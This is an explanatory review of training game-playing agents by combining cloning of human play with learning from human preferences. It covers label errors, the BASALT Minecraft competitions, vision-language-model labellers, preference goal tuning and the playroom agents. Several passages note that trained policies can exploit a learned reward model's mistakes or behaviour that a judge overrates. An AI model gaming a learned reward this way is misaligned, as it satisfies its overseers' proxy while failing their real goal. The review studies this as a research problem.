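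The gap between the crowd and the researchers may be smaller than it looks. The researchers' percentages leave out ties. If ties counted as misses, the researchers would have matched the true ranking on 80–85% of pairs. The tasks also differ, and it is probably easier to see whether a drawer is opening than which of two robots is running better.

Information theory gives a rough measure of what such errors cost. If a label is wrong with probability $q$, regardless of the pair, the most information it can carry is

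$$I(q) = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. A label that is right 97% of the time carries 0.81 bits, one that is right 73% of the time carries 0.16, and one that is right 64% of the time carries 0.06. By this measure, 100 careful labels are worth about 500 crowd labels for HalfCheetah or 1,400 for Hopper. Real errors are more common on close pairs, so these numbers are only a guide.

Atari annotators made fewer mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that 5–10% of their labels were wrong. Errors at this rate had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Christiano and colleagues found that 5,500 human labels were often about as useful as 3,300 error-free labels from a program. They suggest this was because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, or labelled in bursts, so that too many labels covered the same stage of training.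 Their results with human labels are less certain because they come from one run per game.

The instructions given to labellers also matter. On a simulated four-legged robot, human labels worked better than the program's labels, apparently because Christiano and colleagues had asked people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright.

Collecting more labels does not correct errors that people make consistently. Ibarz and colleagues' annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They meant to encourage exploration, but their preferences led agents to repeat the same fruitless behaviour.

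### Disagreement between people, and with oneself

When there is no true reward, researchers can only measure how much people agree. For *PlaySuite* (2026), a benchmark of game-playing models, six people independently rated progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale. Two raters were within one level of each other 93% of the time. This is a lenient test, since two people choosing levels at random would pass it 52% of the time.

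A stricter measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $D$ is the average squared difference between ratings. Alpha is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. The six people scored 0.624, so their disagreement was 38% of what chance would give. They were rating how far a player got, which should be easier to agree on than the beauty of a waterfall.

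The live scores in Pref-GUIDE suggest that one person's standards can also change within minutes. Ji and Chen show examples of near-identical moments with very different scores, all from a single person. But for most of the 50 people who scored the agents, they found no clear relation between how the behaviour looked and how it scored.

To handle differences between people, Ji and Chen train a separate reward model on each person's scores, run all 50 models on every pair of snippets, and use the average result as the label. Training on these labels produced the best agents in all three games. In the two games where Ji and Chen also had a reward designed by experts, these agents beat the ones trained on that reward. Training one reward model on everybody's pooled answers worked less well in those two games.

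However, voting takes much more human time. Fifty people scoring for ten minutes each spend more than eight hours in total on a single game. Voting also cannot remove a mistake that most people share, such as marking an agent down for dying when the real goal does not penalise death.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Two studies tried to reduce labelling by asking people only about the most informative pairs, but neither found this reliably better than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and sent people those on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than random choice. Ibarz and colleagues found selection by disagreement no better than random choice, and it slowed down updates to the reward model, so they dropped it. One possible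 reason is that reward models disagree most about clips of similar quality, which people also find hard to compare.

To rank the competitors, BASALT's organisers used a system that picked the two agents whose comparison would most reduce the uncertainty in the ranking. The system had to estimate only one skill rating for each of 17 agents, which is much simpler than training a reward model to estimate the value of every situation in the game.

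Both Atari projects also reduced labelling by requesting labels less often as training went on. In Ibarz and colleagues' schedule, the final rate was about one eleventh of the initial rate. This gives the reward model a good foundation but leaves fewer labels for the later stages, when the policy differs most from the clone.

### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, can compare images from a game without the fatigue that affects human labellers. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four short Minecraft tasks. The model receives two images from the agent's play and a written goal, and picks the image that is closer to the goal. Its answers are used to train two reward models. One scores a single image. The other compares the current image with a slightly earlier one and gives a reward of 1 for progress, −1 for a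 setback and 0 if the comparison is uncertain. The agent learns from a weighted average of the two models' outputs.

The second reward model helps when no single image is better than another. In one test, the agent had to keep moving clockwise around a ring. Scoring single images failed because every position on the ring is both ahead of and behind every other, but comparing images with earlier ones worked.

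The table shows how accurate the best all-round labeller, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was on the Minecraft tasks, and how often the trained agents succeeded.

| Task | Label accuracy | Success with both reward models | Success with an earlier method that scores single images | Success with a detailed hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 82% | 85% | 53% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 78% | 95% | 50% | 38% |
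| Shear a sheep | 80% | 70% | 47% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 76% | 52% | 29% | 58% |

Model-made labels were therefore good enough to train useful behaviour, and sometimes worked better than a hand-written reward. The success rates come from only three training runs per method, with five test episodes at the best point of each run. The reference labels used to measure accuracy were also automatic, so accuracy here does not measure how often the model agrees with people. Newer models are probably more accurate than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is from 2024.

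Chen and colleagues used single images because they considered models less reliable with several images or video. The main drawback is that the labelling model gets even less information about what happened earlier than a person watching a two-second clip.

Models can now judge whole gameplay videos fairly well. In *PlaySuite*, the open model Qwen3.5-9B was within one level of the human ratings 90.4% of the time, close to the 93% between people. Adding it as a seventh rater lowered alpha only from 0.624 to 0.605. Results depend on the model, and Gemma-4-31B-it scored 77.3% on the same test. The recordings came from agents that were not trained to maximise the judge's ratings. Reinforcement learning on those ratings would favour behaviour that the judge overrates, as it does with any learned reward.

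Labelling existing recordings also avoids the need to run the game. In early experiments reported in *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) had a vision-language model annotate a set of game recordings using written definitions of several rewards. They then trained an agent on the annotated recordings, without further play, to aim for whatever level of reward a user requests. This kind of training provides no labels for the new agent's own mistakes, which the preference stage is supposed to correct.

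### Preferences from demonstrations and interventions

Demonstrations can supply preferences without anyone comparing clips. Ibarz and colleagues, for example, automatically marked the expert's clips as better than the clone's. They paired each of the clone's early clips with a random clip of the expert, which added 1,000 labels to the first 500 comparisons. After adjusting for each game's scoring scale, agents trained with these extra labels and 3,400 comparisons did better in their worst game than agents trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations did in their median game. A program answered the comparisons in all of these runs, so the reduction in comparisons needed might differ with human annotators.

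The method assumes the expert is always better, which is wrong when the expert plays badly or the clip shows nothing important. In Minecraft, a random two-second clip of a human player will often show only walking. The reward model might then learn to recognise smooth, human-looking movement instead of progress on the task.

A person who takes over the controls also shows that they prefer their own action to the agent's. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, get several preference labels from each takeover. Before the agent acts, a model predicts its path over the next few moments if it repeats the same action, and the screen shows this path. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over. Training then treats the person's action $a^+$ as better than the agent's action $a^-$ in the current situation and in the next $L$ predicted ones.

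No reward model is necessary, because the policy learns directly from these preferences. In each situation $s$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to the ratio. If $\beta$ is 1 and the policy gives the agent's old action a probability of 0.6 and the person's action 0.2, the loss is 1.39. It falls to 0.29 if the two probabilities swap. Ordinary cloning on the person's actions continues alongside.

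If $L$ is small, the preferences cover few of the dangerous situations that the agent may reach, but if it is large, many of the labels may be wrong. For example, steering left may be correct ten metres before an obstacle but wrong once the car is beside it. Cai and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between the policy and the person, and the bound includes both sources of error. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, their method needed fewer demonstrations and less monitoring than earlier methods based on interventions.

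For a Minecraft agent that acts on images, the prediction model would have to predict future images, which is harder than predicting a car's path. A person also has to watch the agent throughout. In ten hours, they could watch 50 full-length attempts at the house and correct each one many times, instead of judging 25 pairs. Those corrections could keep the agent out of holes and away from villagers, but they would teach it little about which finished house looks better.

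## What happened when the combination was tried in Minecraft?

Neither of the two BASALT competitions produced an agent that clearly got better by learning from preferences. In 2021, one team trained an accurate reward model but left it out of the final agent because it made no visible difference. In 2022, two teams combined cloning, demonstrations and preferences, and both finished slightly below a baseline that used cloning alone. Later Minecraft experiments had more success, but on much shorter tasks and mostly with labels that did not come from people.

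### How the competitions scored agents

The organisers recorded every agent attempting each task from the same set of starting points. Judges compared pairs of recordings with the same starting point, and could call a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games, converted these judgements into a rating for each agent on each task. The system represents an agent's skill as a bell curve, whose centre moves up after a win and whose width shrinks as more results come in.

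To combine the four tasks, the organisers rescaled each agent's rating $x$:

$$\hat x=\frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,1)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of all agents' ratings on that task. The divisor is never below 1, so tiny differences do not count heavily when all agents perform about equally. An agent's final score is its average over the four tasks. A score of 0 is therefore average for that year's group, which in 2022 included two skilled human players who raised the average.

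Teams also submitted their training code. The organisers retrained the leading agents with up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback, which each team could divide among the four tasks.

### 2021: an accurate reward model that did not help

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in 2021. Only NotYourRL, which came third, tried a preference stage. It largely followed Ibarz and colleagues' Atari method, which trains a network called a Q-function to estimate how much reward will follow each possible action. The Q-function learns first from demonstrations and then from a reward model.

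The team ran short of time, so it labelled pairs of clips by rule instead of asking people. As Shah and colleagues describe, there were three rules:

- A clip of a human player beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of random play.
- A clip from late in an episode beats an earlier one, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end.

The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. But training on its scores did not visibly improve the agent, so NotYourRL submitted the version trained by imitation alone. The team's third place is therefore not evidence for or against learning from human preferences.

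Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task. A reward model can follow the rule about human clips by recognising how people move the camera. If half of the pairs compare a person with the agent, and the reward model gets all of those right, it needs only 60% accuracy on the other pairs to reach 80% overall. Training on such a reward encourages the agent to look around smoothly but does very little to encourage it to empty its bucket.

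The rule about late clips can also be wrong. If an agent falls into a hole after two minutes and stays there, the rule still ranks the clips of it in the hole above the earlier ones. Shah and colleagues expected that real human feedback would have worked better, but none of the top teams used any during training.

### 2022: two attempts at the full hybrid

The organisers made the hybrid the focus of the 2022 competition. Teams could start from VPT, so their agents could already walk around a Minecraft world, and they had a large set of demonstrations of the four tasks. The rules on the official competition page, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, excluded the VPT models from the 30 MB upload limit. The competition drew 63 teams, up from 37 the year before.

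The table gives the scores of the agents most relevant here, from Milani and colleagues.

| Agent | Approach | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | Scripts, image detectors and a cloned policy | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying from the most similar recording | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
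| voggite | Cloning with adjustments for rare actions | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | Cloning, starting from VPT | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | VPT, demonstrations and preferences | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | VPT, demonstrations and preferences | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

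KAIROS and KABasalt came ninth and eleventh of eleven teams in the final table. Both scored slightly higher than the baseline on the house and lower on the animal pen. Their averages differed from the baseline's by far less than the gap of about 2.5 between the baseline and the human players, so the two hybrids probably performed about as well as cloning alone.

KAIROS built its algorithm on IQ-Learn, an imitation method that also trains a Q-function. IQ-Learn does not need a separate reward, because any Q-function implies one. If the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and arrives in situation $s'$, the implied reward is

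$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the value that the Q-function gives to the new situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the action was worth 10 and the new situation is worth 9.5, then with a discount factor close to 1 the step itself must have been worth about 0.5. Training adjusts the Q-function so that this implied reward is higher for what people did than for what the agent does. Unlike ordinary cloning, the method can learn from the agent's own play.

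The team's version, Preference-Based IQ-Learning, added human comparisons. The agent played throughout training, people compared videos of its attempts, and a reward model attached to the VPT network learned from their choices using the Bradley–Terry model. The Q-function then had to fit both the demonstrations and the learned reward. The policy had an extra cloning loss on the demonstrations and a KL penalty for differing from the previous round's policy.

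This design includes some protection for cloned skills, but the two goals of the Q-function can conflict. For example, recordings of people standing in front of a finished waterfall make standing there look valuable, while a judge would prefer an agent that ended the episode. If there are few comparisons, the demonstrations would probably outweigh them. The KL penalty also limits only the size of each change, so many small changes could still move the policy far from the clone.

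KABasalt planned to pretrain its agent with imitation and with preferences taken from demonstrations, then train a reward model on human feedback. Its main contribution was connecting VPT to two standard software libraries, which had incompatible interfaces, and it was still adding features after the competition. Because the system was unfinished, its low score is weak evidence against the planned method.

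### How the winners combined scripts with cloning

GoUp won in 2022 by using machine learning only for the parts of each task that the team could not program. The team noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, looks for a target and then does something there. A VPT policy, trained further by behavioural cloning on the cave recordings, controlled the walking. Image detectors looked for the target, and scripts handled most of the rest. A state machine, which moves between fixed stages, switched control between these parts.

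To build a house, for example, the agent walked until a detector found flat ground. A script then checked that the ground was flat by making the agent take a few actions and comparing the images before and after. If it was not, the agent tried to level it by digging or placing blocks, and moved on if that failed. The agent then built the pillars, walls and door using fixed sequences of key presses, and kept facing the right way using a standard technique for finding straight lines in an image.

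GoUp's approach also needed many human labels. The team labelled 10,000 images for caves and holes, another 10,000 for flat ground, 4,000 for animals and 1,750 for mountain tops. But each label was a simple judgement about one image, such as whether it showed a cave. A person can make that judgement in a moment, whereas comparing two houses can mean watching 24 minutes of video.

GoUp's scripts did not give it good aesthetic judgement. From the judges' answers to more detailed questions, Milani and colleagues found that GoUp made waterfalls about as often as people did but was poor at choosing a location and taking a good picture, which are the parts of the task that preferences are supposed to help with. In the cave task, GoUp searched in sensible places but often failed to find caves, perhaps because its detector missed them.

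The team KAIROS had won in 2021 with a similar mixture. A classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images recognised what the agent was looking at, and a cloned policy, trained only on movement, walked it to a suitable place. Scripts handled the tasks that the agent could not learn from the recordings. KAIROS scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, where no other team scored above 0.21, but it did no better than the baseline on the cave task.

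KAIROS came first in 2021 using scripts. In 2022 it learned from human preferences and came ninth, although that entry won a research prize. Milani and colleagues use the team as an example of how teams can do well on a leaderboard while ignoring the purpose of the competition.

### Fixing rare actions and early endings

Several other teams improved on plain cloning by changing how their agents handled rare key presses, especially the one that ends the episode. In 2021, agents ended the episode by throwing a snowball instead of pressing Escape.

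The team obsidian, which came second that year using IQ-Learn alone, let its agent end an episode only when the policy gave that action a high enough probability. This prevents the agent from ending an episode by chance, but it also means the agent never ends the episode if the probability stays below the threshold.

Memory also helped. Obsidian's network kept a summary of earlier events, so after making a waterfall the agent could stay nearby and end the episode, while similar agents without memory tended to walk away. Shah and colleagues report that this difference often decided whether an attempt succeeded. KAIROS instead used a script that ended the cave task when its classifier was confident that the agent was inside a cave.

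In 2022, the team voggite gave more weight to rare actions during training. It also treated some of these actions as signals that a new stage had begun. For example, once the agent started building, the program made it less likely to walk forward. Voggite came third and did much better than the baseline on the waterfall task. Kanervisto and colleagues had found that extra weight on rare actions did not help by itself, so the stage signals may have mattered more. But voggite also trained a smaller policy on top of VPT's output, so we cannot tell from its score how much each change helped.

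UniTeam came second without training a policy on the tasks. Its agent used VPT to find the moment in the recordings that most resembled its current situation, then copied what the person did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different or after 128 steps. By copying a stretch of play, the agent can reproduce a rare key press without having to predict it.

Part of the team later tested this method on finding caves. In *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) report that it found a cave in 40% of attempts, compared with 15%, 25% and 30% for three sizes of VPT further trained by behavioural cloning on the same 100 recordings. They disabled the Escape key for every agent because it is so rare in the recordings that they expected a cloned agent to ignore or misuse it. They counted five seconds in a cave as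 a success. The figures therefore don't measure whether an agent could decide when to stop, which the competition required.

### Was the method or the budget at fault?

The rules left little computing power or time for the preference stage. The organisers retrained agents on 12 processor cores and one Nvidia Tesla K80, a graphics card from 2014. If a team split the four days of training equally among the four tasks, each task got one day. At normal speed, one copy of Minecraft can run 480 full-length cave searches in a day, or 120 full-length attempts at the house.

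By contrast, Baker and colleagues' longest reinforcement learning runs in Minecraft each had about 1.4 million episodes. Even the ten-second Bleeding Edge task took 9,600 attempts. A BASALT team could run several copies of the game at once or speed it up, but ten times as much play would still leave time to build only 1,200 houses.

Human feedback was just as scarce. Ten hours of feedback over four tasks comes to two and a half hours per task, enough to watch six pairs of full-length house-building attempts. At the speed of the competition's judges, the same time would cover 24 pairs, of which about 13 would have a clear winner. Ibarz and colleagues used 6,800 comparisons for each Atari game.

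But every other team worked under the same limits, and GoUp, UniTeam and voggite all found better uses for their time than a preference stage. The 2022 scores are therefore fairly good evidence that the hybrid is hard to get working on a small budget with new software, though we can't infer much from them about how it would perform on a large budget. More computing might not have helped either, because a policy that trains for longer on a reward model built from a few dozen comparisons has more time to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

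The competition also didn't compare the same agent with and without learning from human preferences, which would have been the most useful test. The leaderboard has one entry per team, so KAIROS's score does not show whether the preferences had no effect, or whether they helped but the rest of the algorithm did worse than plain cloning.

### Why progress was hard to measure

BASALT tasks have no score that teams can use to check whether a change helped. In 2021 the organisers ran a public leaderboard based on human comparisons, but there were too few comparisons for it to be reliable. The final ranking was completely different, so teams that relied on the leaderboard to improve their agents were misled.

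The final ranking was uncertain too. Each agent's rating on a task had a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging over four tasks reduces this to at most 0.35, if the errors are independent. The top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues accept that another round of judging might have changed their order. On the house task, all the agents scored between −0.12 and 0.18, so the ranking is almost no evidence of which agent came closest to building a house.

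Draws made up 80% of the judges' answers in 2021. In 2022 the share was much lower:

| Task | Comparisons | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 28% |
| Waterfall | 682 | 31% |
| Animal pen | 914 | 44% |
| House | 731 | 44% |

The agents had probably become easier to tell apart, since VPT let all of them move around competently and they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. But the judges had also changed, from a small group of hired contractors in 2021 to 65 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in 2022. The 2022 judges also had to justify every answer in writing. The 2022 comparisons also included the two human players and the random agent, whose matches are usually easy to decide.

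Comparing scores from different years does not measure progress either, because each score is relative to that year's agents. The baseline's average fell from −0.21 to −0.32 between the two competitions, even though the 2022 version started from VPT and was almost certainly better.

The BEDD dataset, which the organisers released after the 2022 competition, partly solves this problem. It contains the judges' 3,049 comparisons and videos of 17 agents: 13 teams, the baseline, the random agent and the two people. Researchers can have people compare a new agent with these videos and add it to the existing ranking without repeating the old comparisons. Milani and colleagues ask researchers to use fixed starting points, leave the game unmodified, give the agent only the screen image and have people do the final judging.

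The dataset has 27,905 answers, including the judges' more detailed ones, such as which house better matched the local style. None of the machine-learning agents that Milani and colleagues analysed beat the human players on any question.

Milani and colleagues also suggest using the comparisons to train reward models. This would give the preference stage judgements on whole episodes without new labelling, but not many of them. The house task has 731 comparisons, of which only 411 have a winner. The comparisons are also limited to 17 fixed agents, so they would not cover new behaviour that a policy develops during training.

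### Chopping trees with preferences taken from demonstrations

Members of KAIROS tried a simpler version of their approach on a task with a known score. In *DIP-RL*, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to chop trees and collect up to four logs. Every episode began in the same place, so the agent did not have to deal with unfamiliar landscapes.

The researchers collected 25 human demonstrations and used them in three ways. They trained a network to compress the game's images, using these demonstrations and BASALT's cave recordings. They trained the reinforcement learning algorithm on a mixture of human steps and the agent's own. They trained the reward model on pairs of clips, one human and one from the agent, and a program always marked the human clip as better, a rule NotYourRL had also used.

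VPT's controls allow 8,641 button combinations and 121 camera movements. The researchers considered these too many to learn from their small dataset, so they also reduced their agent's controls to 24 button combinations and 9 camera movements.

They compared this method with three others: ordinary cloning, reinforcement learning on the true number of logs, and SQIL, an imitation method that gives a reward of 1 to every human step and 0 to every agent step. Every method except cloning trained for 800,000 steps, or about 11 hours of game time.

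Averaged over training, DIP-RL collected 149% more logs per episode than reinforcement learning on the true score. SQIL, which uses a much simpler reward, collected 184% more, beating DIP-RL by 14%. Novoseller and colleagues think DIP-RL did worse because its reward kept changing as the reward model learned. They also had to penalise large rewards to keep training stable.

DIP-RL matched the human maximum of four logs in its best episode, and SQIL came close. The best episode is a generous measure, because an agent that succeeds in only 5% of episodes has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100.

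Always preferring the human clip also limits what the reward model can learn. Even when the agent chops a tree as well as a person, the program marks its clip as worse, so the labels no longer help it to chop better. The rule can help an agent imitate people, but not learn which people's waterfalls look better.

### Tuning the goal and leaving the policy alone

In *Preference Goal Tuning*, originally titled *Optimizing Latent Goal by Learning from Trajectory Preference*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) got better results with a method that leaves the cloned policy unchanged. They applied it to GROOT and STEVE-1, two Minecraft policies that learned to follow instructions from recorded play. A network turns each instruction, such as a short video or a line of text, into a list of numbers called the goal, which the policy receives along with the image at every step. In GROOT, the goal has 512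 numbers.

Training starts from an ordinary instruction. The policy plays a few hundred short attempts, and a program picks out the 180 best and the 180 worst. The method then adjusts the goal so that the policy would be more likely to produce the good attempts and less likely to produce the bad ones. The policy's own weights stay fixed, and there is no reward model. For a good attempt $w$ and a bad attempt $l$, the loss is

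$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a^w_t\mid s^w_t,g)}{\pi(a^w_t\mid s^w_t,g_{\text{ref}})}-\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a^l_t\mid s^l_t,g)}{\pi(a^l_t\mid s^l_t,g_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $g$ is the new goal, $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the one that produced the attempts, and $\beta$ is 0.6. This is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, a method from language models. Each attempt lasts at most 200 steps, or ten seconds. If the new goal makes every action in the good attempt 1% more likely and every action in the bad one 1% less likely, $\Delta$ is 4 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.09.

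The researchers tested 17 tasks, such as collecting wood and making a crafting table. Performance rose by an average of 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1. When they changed the surroundings, for example by using a new map or moving an object, the gains were 73.8% for GROOT and 36.9% for STEVE-1.

A few large gains from very low starting points dominate these averages. On one task, GROOT's success rate rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, an improvement of 517%. The median gains in the original surroundings were still substantial, at 34% for GROOT and 30% for STEVE-1. STEVE-1 got worse on one task and never succeeded on two others, either before or after. Zhao and colleagues point out that the method cannot improve a policy that never succeeds. Baker and colleagues' agent similarly could not learn to smelt iron.

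Two further comparisons show what the preferences and the fixed policy each contributed. The figures are GROOT's success rates at mining obsidian.

| Training | Original surroundings | Changed surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 4.2% |
| Adjust the goal by cloning the good attempts | 18.2% | Not reported |
| Adjust the goal using good and bad attempts | 57.2% | 8.2% |
| Adjust the whole policy using good and bad attempts | 62.2% | 6.0% |

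Cloning only the good attempts made the agent much worse at this task and had little effect on three others. The bad attempts therefore contained information that the good ones lacked, probably because good and bad attempts share many actions.

Adjusting all 86 million of the policy's weights worked about as well as, or better than, adjusting only the goal on four of six tasks in the original surroundings. In changed surroundings, adjusting only the goal did better on all six, by an average of 13.4%. Zhao and colleagues think the fully adjusted policy had partly memorised the places where it trained. Keeping the policy fixed also preserves its original skills for use with other goals.

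The tuned goals also helped in longer tasks when a separate planning program chose the order of the steps. The agent's success rate at making the hardest of five wooden items from scratch rose from 37.8% to 64.9%. A 2026 revision of the paper also reports gains on a robot-arm policy, with ten good and ten bad attempts per task.

The same loss would be harder to use on a whole BASALT episode. The house task lasts 14,400 steps, so changing the probability of each action by only 0.014% would lower the loss as much as a 1% change does over 200 steps. Training could then fit the labels while hardly changing how the agent plays, unless the designers chose a much smaller $\beta$.

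Nearly all the labels in these experiments came from the game's own rewards. Zhao and colleagues left out building tasks because the game does not score them, so their main results do not cover goals like BASALT's. They ran one small test with human rankings, in which the agent had to climb a hill step by step. People ranked the agent's own attempts, and training used 40 good attempts and 40 bad ones. The agent's TrueSkill rating rose from 24.8 to 26.0, but each rating had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

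## Where has the combination worked, and when does another method do better?

The strongest evidence for combining the two methods comes from a simulated playroom. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) cloned human play and then added a preference stage based on millions of human judgements. The resulting agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions with people, compared with about 96% for people in the same role.

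### Marking progress within one recording

The playroom is a 3D house full of household objects. A person called the setter gives the agent instructions to carry out, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub, or questions to answer. Sessions last five minutes, and those in the final tests contained 3.5 instructions on average.

Two sessions are hard to compare because they have different rooms, instructions and conversations. Annotators therefore watched one recording at a time and marked the moments when the agent moved towards or away from its goal. For example, they gave a positive mark when the agent picked up the tissue roll and a negative mark when it dropped the roll on the floor. They left about 14 marks per session, or one every 21 seconds.

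The researchers treated each mark as a comparison between two moments in the same session. A positive mark means that the annotator prefers the situation after it to the one before. The reward model gives each moment a number called its utility, $U$, based on everything the agent has seen and heard so far. For an earlier moment $t$ and a later moment $t'$, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(\text{later moment is better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_{t'}-U_t)}}$$

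Training raises this probability if the marks between the two moments are all positive and lowers it if they are all negative. It skips pairs with both positive and negative marks between them, because the annotator has not indicated whether the gains outweigh the losses.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U_{t+1}-U_t$$

Suppose the utility starts at 0, rises to 1.5 when the agent picks up the roll, falls to 0.5 when it drops the roll, and reaches 2 when the roll is in the bathtub. The rewards are then 1.5, −1 and 1.5, for a total of 2. An agent that keeps picking up and dropping the roll gains almost nothing if the utility returns to the same level each time. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the rewards unchanged. This avoids one problem with ordinary clip comparisons, where an arbitrary constant in the reward can encourage a Minecraft agent to stand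 beside its waterfall instead of ending the episode.

The researchers also created false examples for about a third of the sessions. In some, a program replaced the setter's instruction with one from another session, so the movements no longer matched the instruction. A reward model can't identify these examples by checking whether the movement looks smooth and human. The automatic labels in the 2021 BASALT competition were probably weaker because a reward model could predict them that way.

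### What the preference stage added

During reinforcement learning, the researchers restored the starting layout of a recorded session and replayed the setter's behaviour while the agent acted freely. This let the agent practise without a live partner, although the replayed setter could not respond to the agent's actions. The agent started from the cloned policy and kept training on human recordings alongside the learned reward, much as Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents had.

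The study directly compared cloning with and without the preference stage, which the BASALT competitions did not do. In an automatic test of placing one object next to another, the clone stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates, but adding the preference stage roughly doubled its success rate. The hybrid, with 71 million parameters, also beat a clone with 165 million.

People then judged the agents on 162 scenarios from sessions in which setters had tried to give the agent difficult requests. The hybrid finished these sooner than the clone and did significantly better, both here and in live sessions. The improvement was larger for moving around and handling objects than for answering questions.

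The main reward model learned from recordings made before reinforcement learning began, so reward model drift could have undermined training. The agent still improved greatly, perhaps because there were so many labels and the cloning loss kept its behaviour close to that of humans. But Abramson and colleagues describe such reward models as useful only near the current policy, and recommend collecting more labels as training proceeds.

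They tested this on building towers. They recorded and labelled 55,000 sessions with the clone and trained an improved agent. They then recorded and labelled another 66,000 sessions with that agent, updated the reward model and trained again. The second agent did better than the first and scored higher than people on the tower tests.

### Conditions that are hard to reproduce

This success took a lot of human feedback. Abramson and colleagues collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions. At five minutes each, those sessions contain about 30,000 hours of play, including about 10,000 hours from the two rounds of tower-building. Each BASALT team could use ten hours of feedback. Annotators could skip through the recordings, so marking may have taken less time than the play itself, but people also spent time playing in those sessions.

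The tasks were short as well, and an observer could usually see whether the agent was making progress. The clone could already do many of them, so reinforcement learning had successful behaviour to build on. The Bleeding Edge experiments and preference goal tuning had similar advantages, because attempts lasted about ten seconds and the policies already succeeded some of the time. In Atari, preferences improved on imitation in most of the nine games. Episodes there were longer, but the controls and goals were much simpler than in Minecraft.

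Marking progress would make labelling long Minecraft recordings more efficient. Watching two five-minute waterfall attempts takes ten minutes and produces one comparison. In the same ten minutes, an annotator working at the playroom rate could leave about 28 marks.

However, people may mark a useful action as a setback if its benefit comes later. For example, levelling a hill before building a house can look like pointless damage. Abramson and colleagues warn that such marks could produce short-sighted agents, especially since training weights every mark equally. Their tests do not show whether the method works for a planned twelve-minute project.

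Progress marks within one recording also provide little direct information about taste. An annotator may mark a finished roof as progress in two attempts even if one house is much uglier. A BASALT agent would probably need progress marks to learn how to build and comparisons of finished houses to learn which ones people like.

### More imitation, from more kinds of play

A developer can also skip the preference stage and put the effort into better demonstrations. This avoids reward model drift, because there is no learned reward, and removes a second stage that could erase cloned skills. However, it requires a large collection of recordings, and the policy still learns the players' bad habits.

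*Lumine* (2025) describes ByteDance Seed's test of this approach in the role-playing game Genshin Impact. The agent was built on a vision-language model and trained in three stages. The first used 1,731 hours of human play to teach basic actions, the second used 200 hours of play with instructions, and the third used 15 hours of data with written reasoning. During the first stage, the agent learned to handle objects, then to do basic fighting and use menus, and then to navigate and understand the game's rules.

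Lumine completed more than 80% of a range of tasks lasting from ten seconds to several minutes. It also finished a storyline that takes people about five hours. The reasoning data covered only the first hour or so, although the first stage's recordings covered the whole storyline. The agent issues 30 actions a second, so five hours of play involves about 540,000 actions, compared with 14,400 steps in the Minecraft house task.

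Compounding error did not prevent this, probably because a player can recover from most errors in such games. The missions also guide the player from one step to the next, whereas a Minecraft player has to decide what sort of house to build and where.

*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes a successor trained on over 10,000 hours of play in 134 games. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours. It also completed Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion that was not in its training data. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the average player takes about 27.3 hours to finish Cyberpunk 2077's main story.

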